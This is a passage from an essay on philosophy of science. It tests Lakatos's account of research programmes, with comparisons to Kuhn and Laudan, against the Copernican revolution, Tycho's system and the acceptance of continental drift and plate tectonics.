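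Each was right about one of the two theories that replaced Bohr's. Werner Heisenberg arrived at matrix mechanics by working on the dispersion of light, one of the problems that had produced the crisis. De Broglie started from relativity and Einstein's particles of light, both from 1905, and was not trying to repair Bohr's atom. But few physicists believed in particles of light until Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments in 1922–23, so few would probably have built on a paper published in 1914.

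The American philosopher Larry Laudan offered another account in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* identifies consensus as central to Kuhn's account, novel predictions to Lakatos's and solved problems to Laudan's. Laudan called his units research traditions. He allowed their central assumptions to change gradually, so he need not say that Clairaut left Newton's programme for two years by proposing a change to the law of gravitation. He judged a tradition by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the difficulties it creates, which include contradictions as well as observations it cannot explain. A solved problem counts the same whether or not the facts were known beforehand.

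Laudan also separated acceptance from pursuit. Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, on balance, but they may reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster. Suppose we could count problems, and the consensus has a score of 30 and gains 1 a year, while a new rival has a score of 5 and gains 2.5 a year. On Laudan's view, a scientist should accept the consensus but can reasonably work on the rival, which would draw level after 25/1.5, or about 17 years, if both rates lasted. Nobody knows how to count or weigh problems so exactly, and Laudan and Rachel Laudan later argued that specialists may apply different standards.

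| | Kuhn | Lakatos | Laudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do most specialists switch? | After a crisis, when enough of them find the new paradigm persuasive | After one programme has made confirmed new predictions and the other has failed to recover | When the new tradition has the better balance of solved problems |
| Who works on the rival first? | People who trust its promise, often young or new to the field | Anyone, at any time | People who see it solving problems faster |
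| Must a crisis come first? | Usually | No | No |

Kuhn has difficulty explaining why anyone would join a new paradigm early, when the old one has a record of solving puzzles and the new one does not. The philosopher Chris Haufe calls this the puzzle of promise, according to a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. Kuhn wrote that early supporters must rely on faith. Laudan's answer is that they can judge by the rate of progress, which they can at least observe. Lakatos allowed scientists to join a young programme but gave them little reason to prefer one to another.

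Remarks like the one about faith led Lakatos to accuse Kuhn of treating revolutions as irrational. McMullin's *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* notes how unanimous philosophers' first responses to Kuhn were on this point. *Kant on Wheels*, in the London Review of Books, gives a fairer reading, that reasoning becomes more complicated and messy during revolutions but not irrational.

John Worrall (2009), in *Normal Science and Dogmatism, Paradigms and Progress*, describes the differences between Popper and Kuhn as sharp and apparently rather deep, although Kuhn at first played them down. Popper thought criticism was central to science, while Kuhn thought a field becomes a science when its members stop arguing about fundamentals. Lakatos hoped to reconcile them by keeping Popper's view that theory change is rational and Kuhn's description of how scientists treat failed predictions.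 In his epilogue to Frigg and colleagues' 2025 volume, Worrall returns to whether Lakatos was right about Kuhn and whether Lakatos's synthesis preserves the rationality of theory change. The editors, who include Worrall, report no consensus on whether the synthesis succeeds. In the same volume, Samuel Schindler argues that Lakatos has no better claim to rationality than Kuhn.

Schindler's conclusion is persuasive if a rational account must show scientists when to switch. In 1805 a physicist could not have used either Lakatos's standard or Kuhn's to decide whether to side with Young. Lakatos does better at judging the contest afterwards, since Kuhn offers no rule that would settle it. Lakatos asks which side made new predictions that came true, and by 1830 that was clearly the wave theory.

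### How does the news reach anyone?

Lakatos explained how scientists build on a hard core once they have one, but said little about where it comes from. De Broglie's idea and the discovery of isotopes both came from outside the programmes whose problems they solved. His advice to encourage competition makes such help more likely, but it does not explain who will think of the new idea, or when.

He also said little about how individual scientists come to change sides. He held that science grows in a world of ideas, and that the picture of it in any one scientist's mind is usually a caricature. Yet the contest between programmes ends only when people decide to stop working on one of them. In a footnote about Prout, Lakatos suggested that setbacks lead scientists to move to programmes that offer "cheaper successes" at the time. He added that nobody can fully understand the history of science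 without mob psychology, which he had accused Kuhn of relying on.

Lakatos's account of Bohr contains two conversions that happen almost as he would wish. Alfred Fowler, whose objection about helium Bohr had turned into evidence, soon gave up his doubts and joined the programme. Einstein had earlier rejected a similar idea of his own about the atom, but when the chemist George de Hevesy told him about Fowler's helium lines, Einstein called Bohr's theory one of the greatest discoveries. Both men responded to a successful prediction, though Fowler had made the measurements himself and Einstein heard of them from a friend. Fresnel, by contrast, had not read Young's work on interference, partly because he knew no English, and in 1815 he repeated much of it.

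## Did Copernican astronomy win for the reasons Lakatos gave?

Copernicus's theory spread far more slowly than Fresnel's wave theory, which most physicists accepted within about twenty years. Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, and the historian Robert Westman could find only ten people who had committed themselves to it before 1600. In *Copernicus' First Friends*, Tredwell and Barker (2004) revised the list, extended it to 1610 and counted eleven people. Some of these people wavered. Diego de Zúñiga, a Spanish friar, endorsed the moving Earth in 1584 and rejected it in 1596. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe reported that Christoph Rothmann had recanted after visiting him.

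Many more astronomers admired Copernicus's work without believing that the Earth moved. Erasmus Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg, used Copernicus's models to calculate the *Prutenic Tables* of planetary positions (1551), but he showed no interest in the idea that the Earth moves. A mathematician could keep the calculations and convert them to a system in which the Earth is at rest.

Lakatos's account has to explain both why a few people accepted Copernican astronomy early and why everyone else eventually did. The early supporters may have had good reasons that did little to persuade anyone else.

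### What follows from Copernicus's basic model

At first Lakatos could not explain why even a few astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory before 1610. By his original definition, Copernicus's programme had no confirmed novel fact until Galileo observed the phases of Venus that year. Accuracy could not explain their support, since Ptolemy's theory sometimes put Mars nearly 5° out of place (ten times the width of the full moon) and Copernicus's was nearly as bad. Nor could simplicity, because Copernicus needed about as many circles as Ptolemy. In a January 1973 talk, later published as *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?*, Lakatos and Elie Zahar turned to Zahar's criterion, under which a known fact counts as novel if the theorist was not trying to explain it.

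In Ptolemy's second-century model, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger circle. By choosing the circles' sizes and speeds for each planet, Ptolemy could match its motion fairly well. In Copernicus's basic model, the planets, including the Earth, move steadily on circles around the Sun, and those farther out take longer. Lakatos and Zahar argued that several facts follow from this model before anyone adjusts it to fit observations.

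Planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but now and then one appears to reverse, moving westwards for some weeks or months before resuming its course. In Copernicus's model, we see this whenever the Earth overtakes another planet or another planet overtakes the Earth. The Earth moves faster than Mars, so as we pass it, Mars seems to slip back against the stars, as a slower car seems to slip back against distant hills when you overtake it. Ptolemy's model gives backward motion only because he gave each planet an epicycle of the right size and speed.

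The basic Copernican model also implies when the outer planets appear to move backwards. The Earth can overtake Mars, Jupiter or Saturn only by passing between the planet and the Sun. The planet is then opposite the Sun in our sky, and it looks brightest because it is closest to us. Ptolemy got the same timing by tying the motion on all three epicycles to the Sun's motion, but his theory didn't explain why they should be linked.

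Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun because their orbits lie inside ours. Each planet appears farthest from the Sun when our line of sight just touches its orbit, which for Venus is at an angle of about 46°. Ptolemy instead assumed that the centres of the two planets' epicycles always lie in the direction of the Sun.

Astronomers can also calculate how large the orbits are. When Venus is at its greatest angle from the Sun, the Sun, Venus and the Earth form a right-angled triangle, so Venus's distance from the Sun is sin 46°, or 0.72, of the Earth's. For an outer planet they need its period first. If t is the time between its backward spells and Tₑ is one year, its period T follows from

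1/T = 1/Tₑ − 1/t.

Mars moves backwards every 780 days, so it takes 1/(1/365.25 − 1/780), or 687, days to go around the Sun. (For Mercury and Venus the minus becomes a plus.) About 106 days after being opposite the Sun, Mars is 90° from the Sun in our sky. By then the Earth has travelled 104.5° around its orbit and Mars 55.5°, so they are 49° apart as seen from the Sun. Mars is therefore 1/cos 49°, or 1.52, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

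Because T must be positive, the formula also implies that an outer planet's backward spells come more than a year apart, as they do for all three planets.

| Planet | Days between backward spells | Typical length of backward arc | Period | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 116 | 14° | 88 days | 0.39 |
| Venus | 584 | 16° | 225 days | 0.72 |
| Mars | 780 | 16° | 687 days | 1.52 |
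| Jupiter | 399 | 10° | 11.9 years | 5.2 |
| Saturn | 378 | 7° | 29.5 years | 9.5 |

Ptolemy's models give only the ratio between the sizes of each planet's two circles. To get distances, astronomers had to add an assumption, such as that the planets' spheres fit inside one another without gaps. In Ptolemy's system, it was a coincidence that each planet's motion includes a part that matches the Sun's yearly motion. In Copernicus's theory, that part is the Earth's own motion, which we mistake for the planet's.

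To show how strongly such facts should count, Lakatos and Zahar imagined two astronomers in cloudy Poland in 1520 who have never seen a planet move backwards. One proposes Copernicus's basic model, and the other puts the Sun and planets on simple circles around the Earth. Reports of backward motion then arrive from the Mediterranean. They confirm the first theory and refute the second, which its inventor must then modify. Lakatos and Zahar concluded that Kepler and Galileo had good objective reasons to adopt the Sun-centred view, but did not claim that these reasons actually persuaded either astronomer.

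### Thomason's objections and Tycho's system

In 1992 the philosopher Neil Thomason replied that most of these facts fail Zahar's own test. Backward motion had been a central problem of astronomy since ancient Greece, and Copernicus was trying to explain it. But according to Vincenzo Crupi's chapter in Frigg and colleagues' 2025 volume, Thomason accepted the lengths of the backward arcs as novel, because they had not seemed relevant to the structure of the cosmos.

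He also objected that the thought experiment is fiction, since every astronomer in 1520 knew about backward motion. The losing theory isn't Ptolemy's either, because simple circles around the Earth are closer to the ideas of Eudoxus, who lived about five centuries before Ptolemy.

Lakatos and Zahar had also counted only one side's successes. If the Earth stands still, the stars should show no parallax, and astronomers saw none. *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism* adds a third astronomer, modelled on Tycho, to the cloudy-skies story. He searches for parallax for six months and finds none. The Earth-centred side now has a confirmed prediction too, and the Copernicans have to repair their theory by supposing that the universe is much larger than anyone had thought.

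If the Earth orbited the Sun, the universe had to be much larger than astronomers had thought. The Earth's motion should make the stars appear to shift over the year, and Tycho believed he could have detected a shift of one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. For the shift to be smaller than that, the stars would have to be at least about 700 times as far away as Saturn. Bright stars looked to him about two arcminutes wide, so at that distance each would be twice as wide as the Earth's whole orbit. The apparent widths are an illusion, but astronomers did not yet know this. Michael Maestlin, Kepler's teacher and one of the eleven Copernicans, answered objections about the size of the universe by appealing to God's omnipotence.

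Thomason's most serious charge was that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho's system. In 1588 Tycho proposed that the five planets circle the Sun, while the Sun, the Moon and the stars circle the Earth. If you take a working model of Copernicus's solar system and hold the Earth still instead of the Sun, you get Tycho's arrangement, with every distance and angle between the Sun and planets unchanged. The facts about backward motion, Mercury and Venus, and the planets' distances therefore follow from Tycho's system by the same geometry. His system also implies that there is no stellar parallax, and it does not conflict with Aristotle's physics of a heavy Earth at rest. Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* argues that it fitted the available data better than Copernicus's system did.

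Tycho's system had its own difficulties. In it, the circles of Mars and the Sun cross, which ruled out the solid spheres that most astronomers believed carried the planets. The comet of 1577 weakened this objection, because it seemed to have passed through those spheres. Tycho's system also required the whole sky to turn once a day, and Maestlin calculated that a star would have to travel 1,200 German miles, nearly 9,000 kilometres, every second. He first used this argument against Ptolemy and later against Tycho.

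### Were the early Copernicans merely lucky?

Many historians and philosophers think the early Copernicans were right without adequate grounds. Crupi calls this the thesis of epistemic luck. Its supporters argue that astronomers could derive every major fact known in 1600 from either a moving or a still Earth, and that simplicity did not settle the matter. Duhem held that logic favored the Copernicans' opponents. Kuhn wrote that Copernicus's arguments could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers". The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought Tycho's theory was clearly the best available until Newton.

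Crupi defends Lakatos and Zahar's conclusion with a different criterion, which leaves out what the theorist was trying to explain. An observed fact F strongly supports a theory T if there is some other observed fact E such that:

1. F follows from T and E together.
2. F does not follow from T alone.
3. E and F are logically independent of each other.

Suppose T is Copernicus's basic model, E is the observation that Mars sometimes stands at a right angle to the Sun, and F is the fact that Mars moves backwards when it is opposite the Sun. Under T, an inner planet never stands at a right angle to the Sun, so E implies that Mars is an outer planet, and F follows. Such inferences often work in both directions. A Copernican can infer that Mercury moves backwards more often than Venus because it lines up with the Sun more often, or the reverse.

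Crupi finds nine facts of this kind. He compares Copernicus's basic model with an equally bare Earth-centred one, in which each planet goes around a still Earth by a combination of a few circular motions. Nobody can infer from the Earth-centred model when Mars will move backwards. Ptolemy's full system, with every size and speed filled in, implies all nine facts without any further observation, so it fails the second condition. Copernicus's full system also fails it, which is why Crupi compares only the basic models.

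This answers the objection about Copernicus's aims well, and Crupi's argument doesn't depend on the cloudy skies. His reply about Tycho is weaker. He classes Tycho's system as a version of Ptolemy's because moving the Sun to the centre of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles turns one into the other without changing any planet's path around the Earth. He treats the bare Earth-centred model as the hard core of both.

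But we could just as well say that Tycho's hard core is that the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. All nine facts then follow from it, as they do from Copernicus's. Crupi could answer that Tycho took the idea from Copernicus, but his criterion isn't supposed to depend on who thought of what, or when. Thomason seems right to trace most of these problems to Lakatos's need to say where one programme ends and another begins.

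The nine facts therefore gave astronomers a good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy from 1543, but no reason to prefer him to Tycho after 1588. They were still a strong reason to work on Copernicus's theory. *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism* concludes that astronomers had good reasons not to accept the Sun-centred system, but that it would have been irrational not to pursue it. This seems the best verdict. Kepler had good reason to work on the theory, though he was perhaps a little lucky that his certainty about it proved right.

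### Did they believe for these reasons?

Crupi finds signs that some astronomers saw the force of this argument. In 1581 the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius dismissed Copernicus's success. He argued that true conclusions can follow from false premises, so a clever man can always find another way to account for the same motions. In 1596 Kepler opened his first major book with what looks like a reply, writing that a Copernican can "infer one phenomenon from another". Clavius was right that cleverness is enough to fit the known facts, but he did not explain why Copernicus's theory should also connect them.

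Others had made a similar case earlier. Tredwell and Barker report that in 1555 Gemma Frisius, a Flemish mathematician and physician, praised Copernicus for explaining facts that Ptolemy could only assume, such as that the outer planets are always midway through their backward motion when opposite the Sun. Rothmann made the same argument in 1588. Georg Joachim Rheticus, who published the first printed account of the theory, and the Dutch mathematician Simon Stevin also stressed the links between the planets' motions and the Sun's. With Kepler, that makes at least five of the eleven.

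The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Maestlin became a committed Copernican because he could find room for the comet of 1577 between the spheres of Venus and the Earth. Giordano Bruno argued that cold bodies must circle hot ones to get warmth, and he once placed Mercury on the Earth's circle, directly opposite the Earth, where the Sun would always hide it. De Zúñiga relied on improved tables and the length of the year, neither of which requires a moving Earth. Galileo wrote to Kepler in 1597 that the theory had let him explain many natural effects, but did not name them. He may have meant the tides, which he wrongly took as proof that the Earth moves. Kepler's favourite argument was that God had spaced the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. He thought this explained why there are exactly six planets, but there are eight.

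### Why did everyone else come round?

If the nine facts were enough to convert astronomers, they should have done so much earlier. Greek astronomers already knew them when Aristarchus of Samos proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, yet on the usual account hardly anyone followed him. Crupi considers this a serious problem for his own side. He favours the historian Lucio Russo's view that Hipparchus and others took up the idea in works that are now lost. One clue is that Seneca, in the first century, reported the opinion that planets only seem to move backwards, as ships under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that most historians disagree with Russo.

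A less adventurous solution is that people often fail to act on good reasons. Lakatos allowed for this. He and Zahar thought that the progressive part of the revolution could have happened at almost any time after Aristotle, and they left why it happened when it did to social and psychological history. In a section he later added alone, Lakatos wrote that historians need further assumptions about how scientists think to explain why they accepted the better theory.

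After 1609, Galileo's telescope showed four moons circling Jupiter, which weakened the objection that the Moon could not circle a moving Earth. It also showed that Venus has a full set of phases. In Ptolemy's system, Venus is always closer to Earth than the Sun is, so we should never see it almost fully lit. The phases ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the Sun.

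Many astronomers therefore left Ptolemy for Tycho. Schuster (2020) judges that Tycho's theory fared better than its rivals in the first fifty years after Copernicus's death. The telescope helped it further. Church Life Journal's *Science Against Copernicus in the Age of Galileo* relates that Johann Locher accepted the phases of Venus as showing that it circles the Sun, but still rejected Copernicus. According to the University of Oklahoma's *Controversy over the Comets*, Giuseppe Biancani's 1620 textbook, which favoured Tycho, became the standard introduction to astronomy in many Jesuit colleges. The Linda Hall Library reports that a typical text published between 1616 and 1660 explained the ancient, Copernican and Tychonic systems, and more likely than not favoured Tycho's as agreeing best with observation and Scripture. The Catholic Church had condemned the idea of a moving Earth in 1616,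 so the influence of the evidence is hard to separate from the Church's.

Kepler made the Sun-centred theory far more accurate. Using Tycho's observations of Mars, he argued in 1609 that the planet moves in an ellipse, driven by a force from the Sun. He later predicted that Mercury would pass across the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi watched it do so from Paris. This was the kind of success Lakatos originally asked for. Yet astronomers could use Kepler's results and still hold that the Earth was at rest. *The Persistence of Tychonism* argues that Maria Cunitz declared herself a follower of Tycho in her *Urania Propitia* (1650), a simpler version of Kepler's tables, and that the Tychonic tradition lasted into the eighteenth century.

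Newton's physics gave astronomers a reason to choose Copernicus over Tycho. The Sun is so much heavier than the planets that the solar system's centre of gravity lies in or near it, so anyone who accepted the theory of gravitation had to accept that the Earth moves. This fits Lakatos's account very well, since Newton's programme was the most progressive he knew of. But Lakatos and Zahar pointed out that Kepler, Galileo and Newton had abandoned Copernicus's own programme, which was to build every planetary motion from uniform circles, and kept only his claim that the Earth goes around the Sun.

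The connections Copernicus found between known facts probably contributed to the wider change, though indirectly. They helped persuade Kepler, and Newton built on Kepler's elliptical orbits.

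## Did continental drift win for the reasons Lakatos gave?

Geologists settled their long dispute over continental drift much faster than astronomers settled theirs over the Earth's motion. For about fifty years, most geologists believed that the continents had always been where they are now. Between April 1966 and the spring of 1967, most of those who knew the new evidence changed their minds. Many later explained why, so historians have to guess less about their reasons than about Galileo's or Maestlin's.

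### Fifty years as a fringe idea

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move sideways over the Earth, and made the case in a 1915 book. He thought they had once formed a single continent, Pangaea. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same sequence of rocks appears in South Africa and Brazil. The two continents share many fossil species from before their proposed separation, and far fewer from after it. Glacial debris about 300 million years old lies in South Africa, South America, Australia and India, although northern lands had a tropical climate at the time. If the continents had been in their present places, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and crossed the equator into India.

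Historians use the name fixists for geologists who thought that continents stay put. Some followed the Austrian Eduard Suess, who held that the Earth shrinks as it cools, wrinkling into mountains like a drying apple. Most American fixists followed James Dwight Dana, who thought continents and oceans were permanent. To explain the fossils, many fixists supposed that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. Wegener replied that continents consist of light rock floating on denser material, so a land bridge could not sink into the ocean floor. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed narrow links like the isthmus of Panama instead, and American geologists widely accepted the idea. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls it "patently ad hoc", since the only evidence for the links was the fossils they were meant to explain.

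Wegener's explanation of what moved the continents was weak. He thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, driven by the Earth's rotation and the tides, but critics found these forces far too weak. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys added that the ocean floor has hills and hollows, so it must be too strong to flow out of a continent's way. Wegener also believed that repeated measurements of longitude showed Greenland moving, but the apparent movement came from measurement errors. In 1928 the British geologist Arthur Holmes offered a better explanation. He suggested that heat from radioactivity makes the rock beneath the crust circulate very slowly, and that these convection currents carry the continents along. Many geologists read Holmes, and some thought he had found the answer, but the idea remained on the fringe. Ruse (1981), in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?*,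 cites a geologist who remembered her colleagues laughing heartily at drift.

British physicists revived the question in the 1950s. When lava cools, it keeps a faint magnetism in the direction of the Earth's field, so old lava shows where the magnetic pole lay. Patrick Blackett's group concluded that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years. Keith Runcorn's group at first thought that the pole had moved and the continents had not. If so, rocks from Europe and North America should give the same path for the pole. They gave two paths, which matched if the Atlantic had once been closed. Runcorn came to support drift, as did most British specialists by 1964, but most American specialists still thought the continents were fixed.

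### The stripes on the sea floor

Meanwhile, ships had found a chain of undersea ridges about 60,000 kilometres long, with a rift valley along the crest. They had also found much less sediment on the ocean floor than an ocean as old as the continents should have collected. In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that hot rock rises at the ridges, becomes new sea floor, spreads to either side, and sinks back into the Earth at the deep trenches along some coasts. The continents ride on this moving floor, so they do not have to plough through it. Hess published the idea in 1962 as "an essay in geopoetry".

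In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Cambridge, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, worked out how to test sea-floor spreading. Geophysicists had learned that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. If new sea floor records the field's direction as it cools, the floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, mirrored on either side of a ridge.

The widths of the stripes are predictable too. If the floor moves away from the ridge at speed v, rock that formed t years ago lies at a distance of v × t on either side. The field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so if v is 4.5 centimetres a year, the magnetism should change direction 35 kilometres from the ridge. A short period from about 1.07 to 0.99 million years ago, when the field briefly pointed the way it does now, should appear as a narrow stripe 45 to 48 kilometres out. A geophysicist who chooses v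 to fit the first stripe has nothing left to adjust to fit the others.

Two journals rejected Morley's paper, one of them with the remark that the idea was better suited to a cocktail party. *Nature* published Vine and Matthews's paper, but almost nobody responded. Their evidence was thin. Ships had mapped a clear set of stripes off the west coast of the United States, but nobody knew of a ridge there. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson identified one, and Vine found that the stripes were fairly symmetrical around it. Their widths matched the known dates of the reversals poorly, but the theory was right. The accepted dates were wrong, as Flamsteed's figures for the moon had been, because they did not yet include the short period a million years ago.

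In April 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler, of the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, showed the American Geophysical Union a new magnetic record, made by the research ship *Eltanin* as it crossed a ridge in the South Pacific. The profile, known as Eltanin 19, was about a thousand kilometres long and almost perfectly symmetrical. It also showed the short period that other researchers had just discovered in lava on land and that Lamont's own scientists had found in cores of ocean sediment.

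Xavier Le Pichon, a French geophysicist at Lamont, had just defended a thesis that rejected Hess's model. In *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2013), he recalls seeing the profile in early May, going home and telling his wife, "The conclusions of my thesis are wrong: Hess is right."

A second test came from earthquakes. In many places a crack in the sea floor separates two pieces of a ridge. Wilson pointed out in 1965 that if the sea floor is spreading, then between the two pieces, the floor on each side of the crack moves away from its own piece of ridge and towards the other. If a single ridge had instead been broken and pulled apart along the crack, the two sides would slip in the opposite direction. He called these cracks transform faults. In November 1966 Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, reported that earthquake records showed the slip Wilson had predicted. At a conference in New York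 that month, the chairman could not find a scientist to defend fixism.

By the spring of 1967 American opinion had turned in favor of drift. That April the American Geophysical Union received some seventy abstracts on sea-floor spreading. Over the next year Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, Jason Morgan, and Le Pichon separately showed that the Earth's surface consists of a small number of rigid plates that move. This theory, plate tectonics, has been the consensus since.

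### Frankel's three programmes

The philosopher Henry Frankel applied Lakatos's account to this history in *The career of continental drift theory* (1979). *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the debate, sets out his argument. Frankel found three competing programmes, whose hard cores were that the Earth has been shrinking, that continents and oceans have kept roughly their original places, and that continents have moved sideways relative to one another. On his account, the drift programme won when Hess's version of it led to a novel prediction, the symmetrical stripes, and data from the *Eltanin* confirmed it.

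The prediction fits Lakatos's account about as well as he could have wanted. Scientists made it three years before anyone had a good record to check it against. Hess had not designed his theory to explain stripes, and fixists had no reason to expect them to be symmetrical. Lakatos would also have approved of how scientists treated the evidence against Hess, which, according to Le Pichon, they set aside for later. For example, the mud in some trenches lay flat, although it should have crumpled if the sea floor was sinking there.

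Frankel thought, however, that the case required two changes to Lakatos's account. Supporters of drift had changed their hard core, since Frankel counted the way continents move as part of it. Wegener's continents ploughed through the ocean floor, Holmes's rode on currents in the mantle, and Hess's were embedded in the floor itself. Lakatos could answer that the core was only the claim that continents move sideways, and that the causes of the movement belonged to the protective belt. That would keep the core fixed, but make it so general that the programme would include people who thought the continents had separated because the Earth was growing, and who had very different plans for research.

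Frankel's other change was to the definition of novelty. He counted a fact as novel for a hypothesis if it is unlike any that members of the same programme have already used to support a hypothesis about the same problem. The stripes were novel by this definition, but another fossil found on both sides of the Atlantic would not have been in 1960, because Wegener had already used such fossils.

Frankel soon came to prefer Larry Laudan's account, which lets central assumptions change and measures progress by the problems solved. By 1985 he had become more of a historian than a philosopher, and he spent decades interviewing and corresponding with participants in the debate. According to Leviton and Aldrich (2014), in *Mary C. Rabbitt History and Philosophy of Geology Award*, he still thinks that Kuhn's model does not fit, since drift and orthodox geology coexisted for more than fifty years.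 But he seems to have become less confident in novelty. In a later study, part of a wider project to test theories of scientific change, he found few cases in which either side solved a problem that its theory was not designed to solve. According to *Henry Frankel*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the two sides were much better at removing counterexamples, mostly by arguing that their rivals' data were unreliable.

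### Why did it take until 1966?

The philosopher Richard Nunan objected in 1984 that if confirmed novel facts persuade scientists, Frankel's definition implies that drift should have won at least several years earlier. Some of the evidence from the 1950s was already novel by that definition, and so was evidence that Wegener had used. Nunan also argued that a fact gives fixists no reason to change sides if they can explain it just as well, even if drifters had never used it before. He therefore proposed that a fact is novel only if the rival hypotheses do not readily explain it, which is close to what Musgrave had said about Mercury. But Nunan found that some of the evidence from the 1950s was novel in this sense too, so his own definition does not explain the delay either.

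McKenzie asked in 1977 why nobody had proposed plate tectonics fifty years earlier, and answered that the evidence on land is too messy. Continental rock crumples and stretches over wide areas, while the ocean floor moves almost rigidly. At sea, earthquakes fall along narrow lines that mark the edges of the plates, and the magnetic stripes are clear. He thought geologists had been right not to rely on the magnetism of rocks on land, because it gives a rock's former latitude but not its longitude, and because the argument depended on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. He wrote that long and complicated chains of reasoning are rarely correct in the earth sciences.

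Oreskes similarly argued in 1988 that Wegener's evidence consisted of resemblances between rocks, fossils and coastlines, whose apparent strength depends on the observer. The evidence of the 1960s came from instrument measurements, analysed partly by computer. Supporters of plate tectonics cited Wegener's resemblances again only afterwards.

We can put this objection in Bayesian terms, using the starting figures from the earlier example. In 1956 a geologist gives drift a probability of 0.05. If she trusts the magnetic method, the difference between the European and American paths raises this to 0.32, as before. If she suspects that errors in the method's assumptions would produce such a difference half the time even without drift, the probability rises only to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.475), or about 0.09. Now suppose she starts from 0.05 again, sees Eltanin 19, and thinks such a pattern would have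 a one in a thousand chance of occurring without spreading. The probability of drift rises to about 0.98. The magnetic paths and the stripes could be equally novel and still differ greatly in strength as evidence.

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, use the same kind of calculation to argue that geologists could rationally have accepted drift thirty years earlier. They treat the evidence from ancient climates, fossils and rocks as three independent results, and give each a probability of 0.9 if the continents have moved and 0.1 if they have not. As in the worked example, three such results raise a geologist's probability for drift from 0.05 to 0.97, if she counts nothing against it. The weak point is the figure of 0.1 for the fossils, which Fano and Macchia choose because they consider the sunken isthmuses ad hoc. They have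 a good case for that, but geologists who believed in isthmuses would have put the figure much higher, so the calculation shows how strong Wegener's evidence looks to someone who already rejects the main alternative.

Oreskes gives different kinds of reasons for the American hostility. American geologists prized weighing several hypotheses at once, and to them Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. They also relied on the principle that the present is the key to the past, but if the continents had moved, a tropical latitude might not have had tropical animals. Finally, American surveyors had very accurately predicted small variations in gravity across the United States. They assumed that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense, and that these differences in density extend to the same depth everywhere. That assumption would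 be false if drifting continents had squeezed and thickened the crust.

In this later essay, Oreskes denies that drift lacked evidence or a cause and attributes its rejection to earlier intellectual commitments. That is hard to reconcile with her 1988 point unless those commitments also affected which evidence counted, which they probably did. A geologist used to predicting gravity with high precision had some reason to be unimpressed by matching rocks.

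### Was plate tectonics still Wegener's theory?

Frankel assumes that one programme lasted from Wegener to 1967. Robert Muir Wood denied this in a 1985 history. He called drift a pseudo-scientific hypothesis "kept afloat only by the hot air of discussion", because its supporters had nothing to measure. He traced plate tectonics instead to the geometry of the sphere, the study of earthquakes, and a nineteenth-century school that thought the Earth's interior was molten. If he is right, the minority view failed and a different theory became the consensus.

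Wood separates the two theories too sharply. They do differ a great deal, and Ruse also says that Hess did not really revive Wegener's hypothesis. But McKenzie, one of the people Wood names as ancestors of plate tectonics, reached it partly through drift. He told Le Pichon that he got his idea in June 1967 while thinking about work from 1964, in which Edward Bullard and two colleagues in Cambridge fitted the continents on either side of the Atlantic together by computer. Bullard had done this to test Wegener's fit, using a theorem of Euler's which implies that any movement of a rigid piece across a sphere is a rotation about some axis. Hess, too, returned to the idea of moving continents because of the magnetic evidence from the 1950s.

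Caamaño-Alegre (2016), in *Drift Theory and Plate Tectonics*, argues that plate tectonics contains drift theory, much as Newton's theory roughly contains Kepler's. Plate tectonics uses all the concepts of drift theory and explains everything that drift theory explained successfully. But her version of Wegener's theory leaves out the forces he proposed, which were what physicists objected to most. Wegener's claim that continents move seems to have survived without his explanation of how they move.

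The geophysicist Jean-Claude Mareschal also objected to Frankel's division, arguing in 1987 that contraction and permanence were not conflicting programmes. He thought the success of drift's rivals was enough to explain why Wegener lost, without appealing to a lack of novel predictions. The American gravity surveys support him. Contraction is much weaker evidence, because it was already in trouble when Wegener wrote. Folding the rock layers of the Alps would have needed an impossibly large shrinkage, and radioactivity gave the Earth a source of heat that Suess had not known about. By Lakatos's standard, drift should have gained from its rival's decline, but few geologists saw the two as the only choices.

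### A theory without a driving force

In the usual account, geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift because he had no mechanism, and accepted plate tectonics because it supplied one. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould popularised a version of this account, arguing in *The Validation of Continental Drift* that geologists finally accepted drift because it followed from their new theory of how the planet works.

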